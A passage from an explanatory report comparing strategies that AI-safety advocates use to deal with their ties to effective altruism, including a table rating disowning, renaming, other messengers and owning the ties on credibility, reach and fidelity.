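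Openness about the label has at least not stopped the movement from recruiting. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum* reports that engagement with its programmes grew by 20–25% in 2025, after falling in the previous two years. But this growth came before the worst attacks, and the people who attend the movement's events are not the people who doubt it.

### Comparing the strategies

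The table rates each strategy on whether people believe the speaker, how many people it reaches and how much of the original concern about catastrophe it keeps.

| Strategy | Credibility | Reach | Fidelity to the original concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disowning the label | Falls if people can check the ties | Little change | High |
| Renaming | Little change, since reporters give the old name | Perhaps wider among officials who dislike "safety" | High in Britain, more mixed in the United States |
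| Other messengers | High among their own followers, weaker if the funding is unclear | Widest | High in the conservatives' letter, low in the data centre protests |
| Owning the ties | Probably higher among people who would find out anyway | Narrow | High |

The fidelity ratings have the best evidence, because anyone can compare what the organisations and campaigns asked for or worked on. The reach of the data centre protests is also well documented. The credibility ratings are mostly judgement. The administration attacked Anthropic and Humans First after both had distanced themselves from effective altruism, but it might have attacked them harder if they had embraced it. Nobody has measured whether officials react differently to a tie that is disclosed than to one they discover.

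Advocates can combine strategies. Kremer could have kept her conservative message and published the terms of the loan, and a union can support a testing bill alongside a group that lists Coefficient Giving among its donors. But denial and openness conflict, because a company that has spent years playing down its ties will find it awkward to start listing them.
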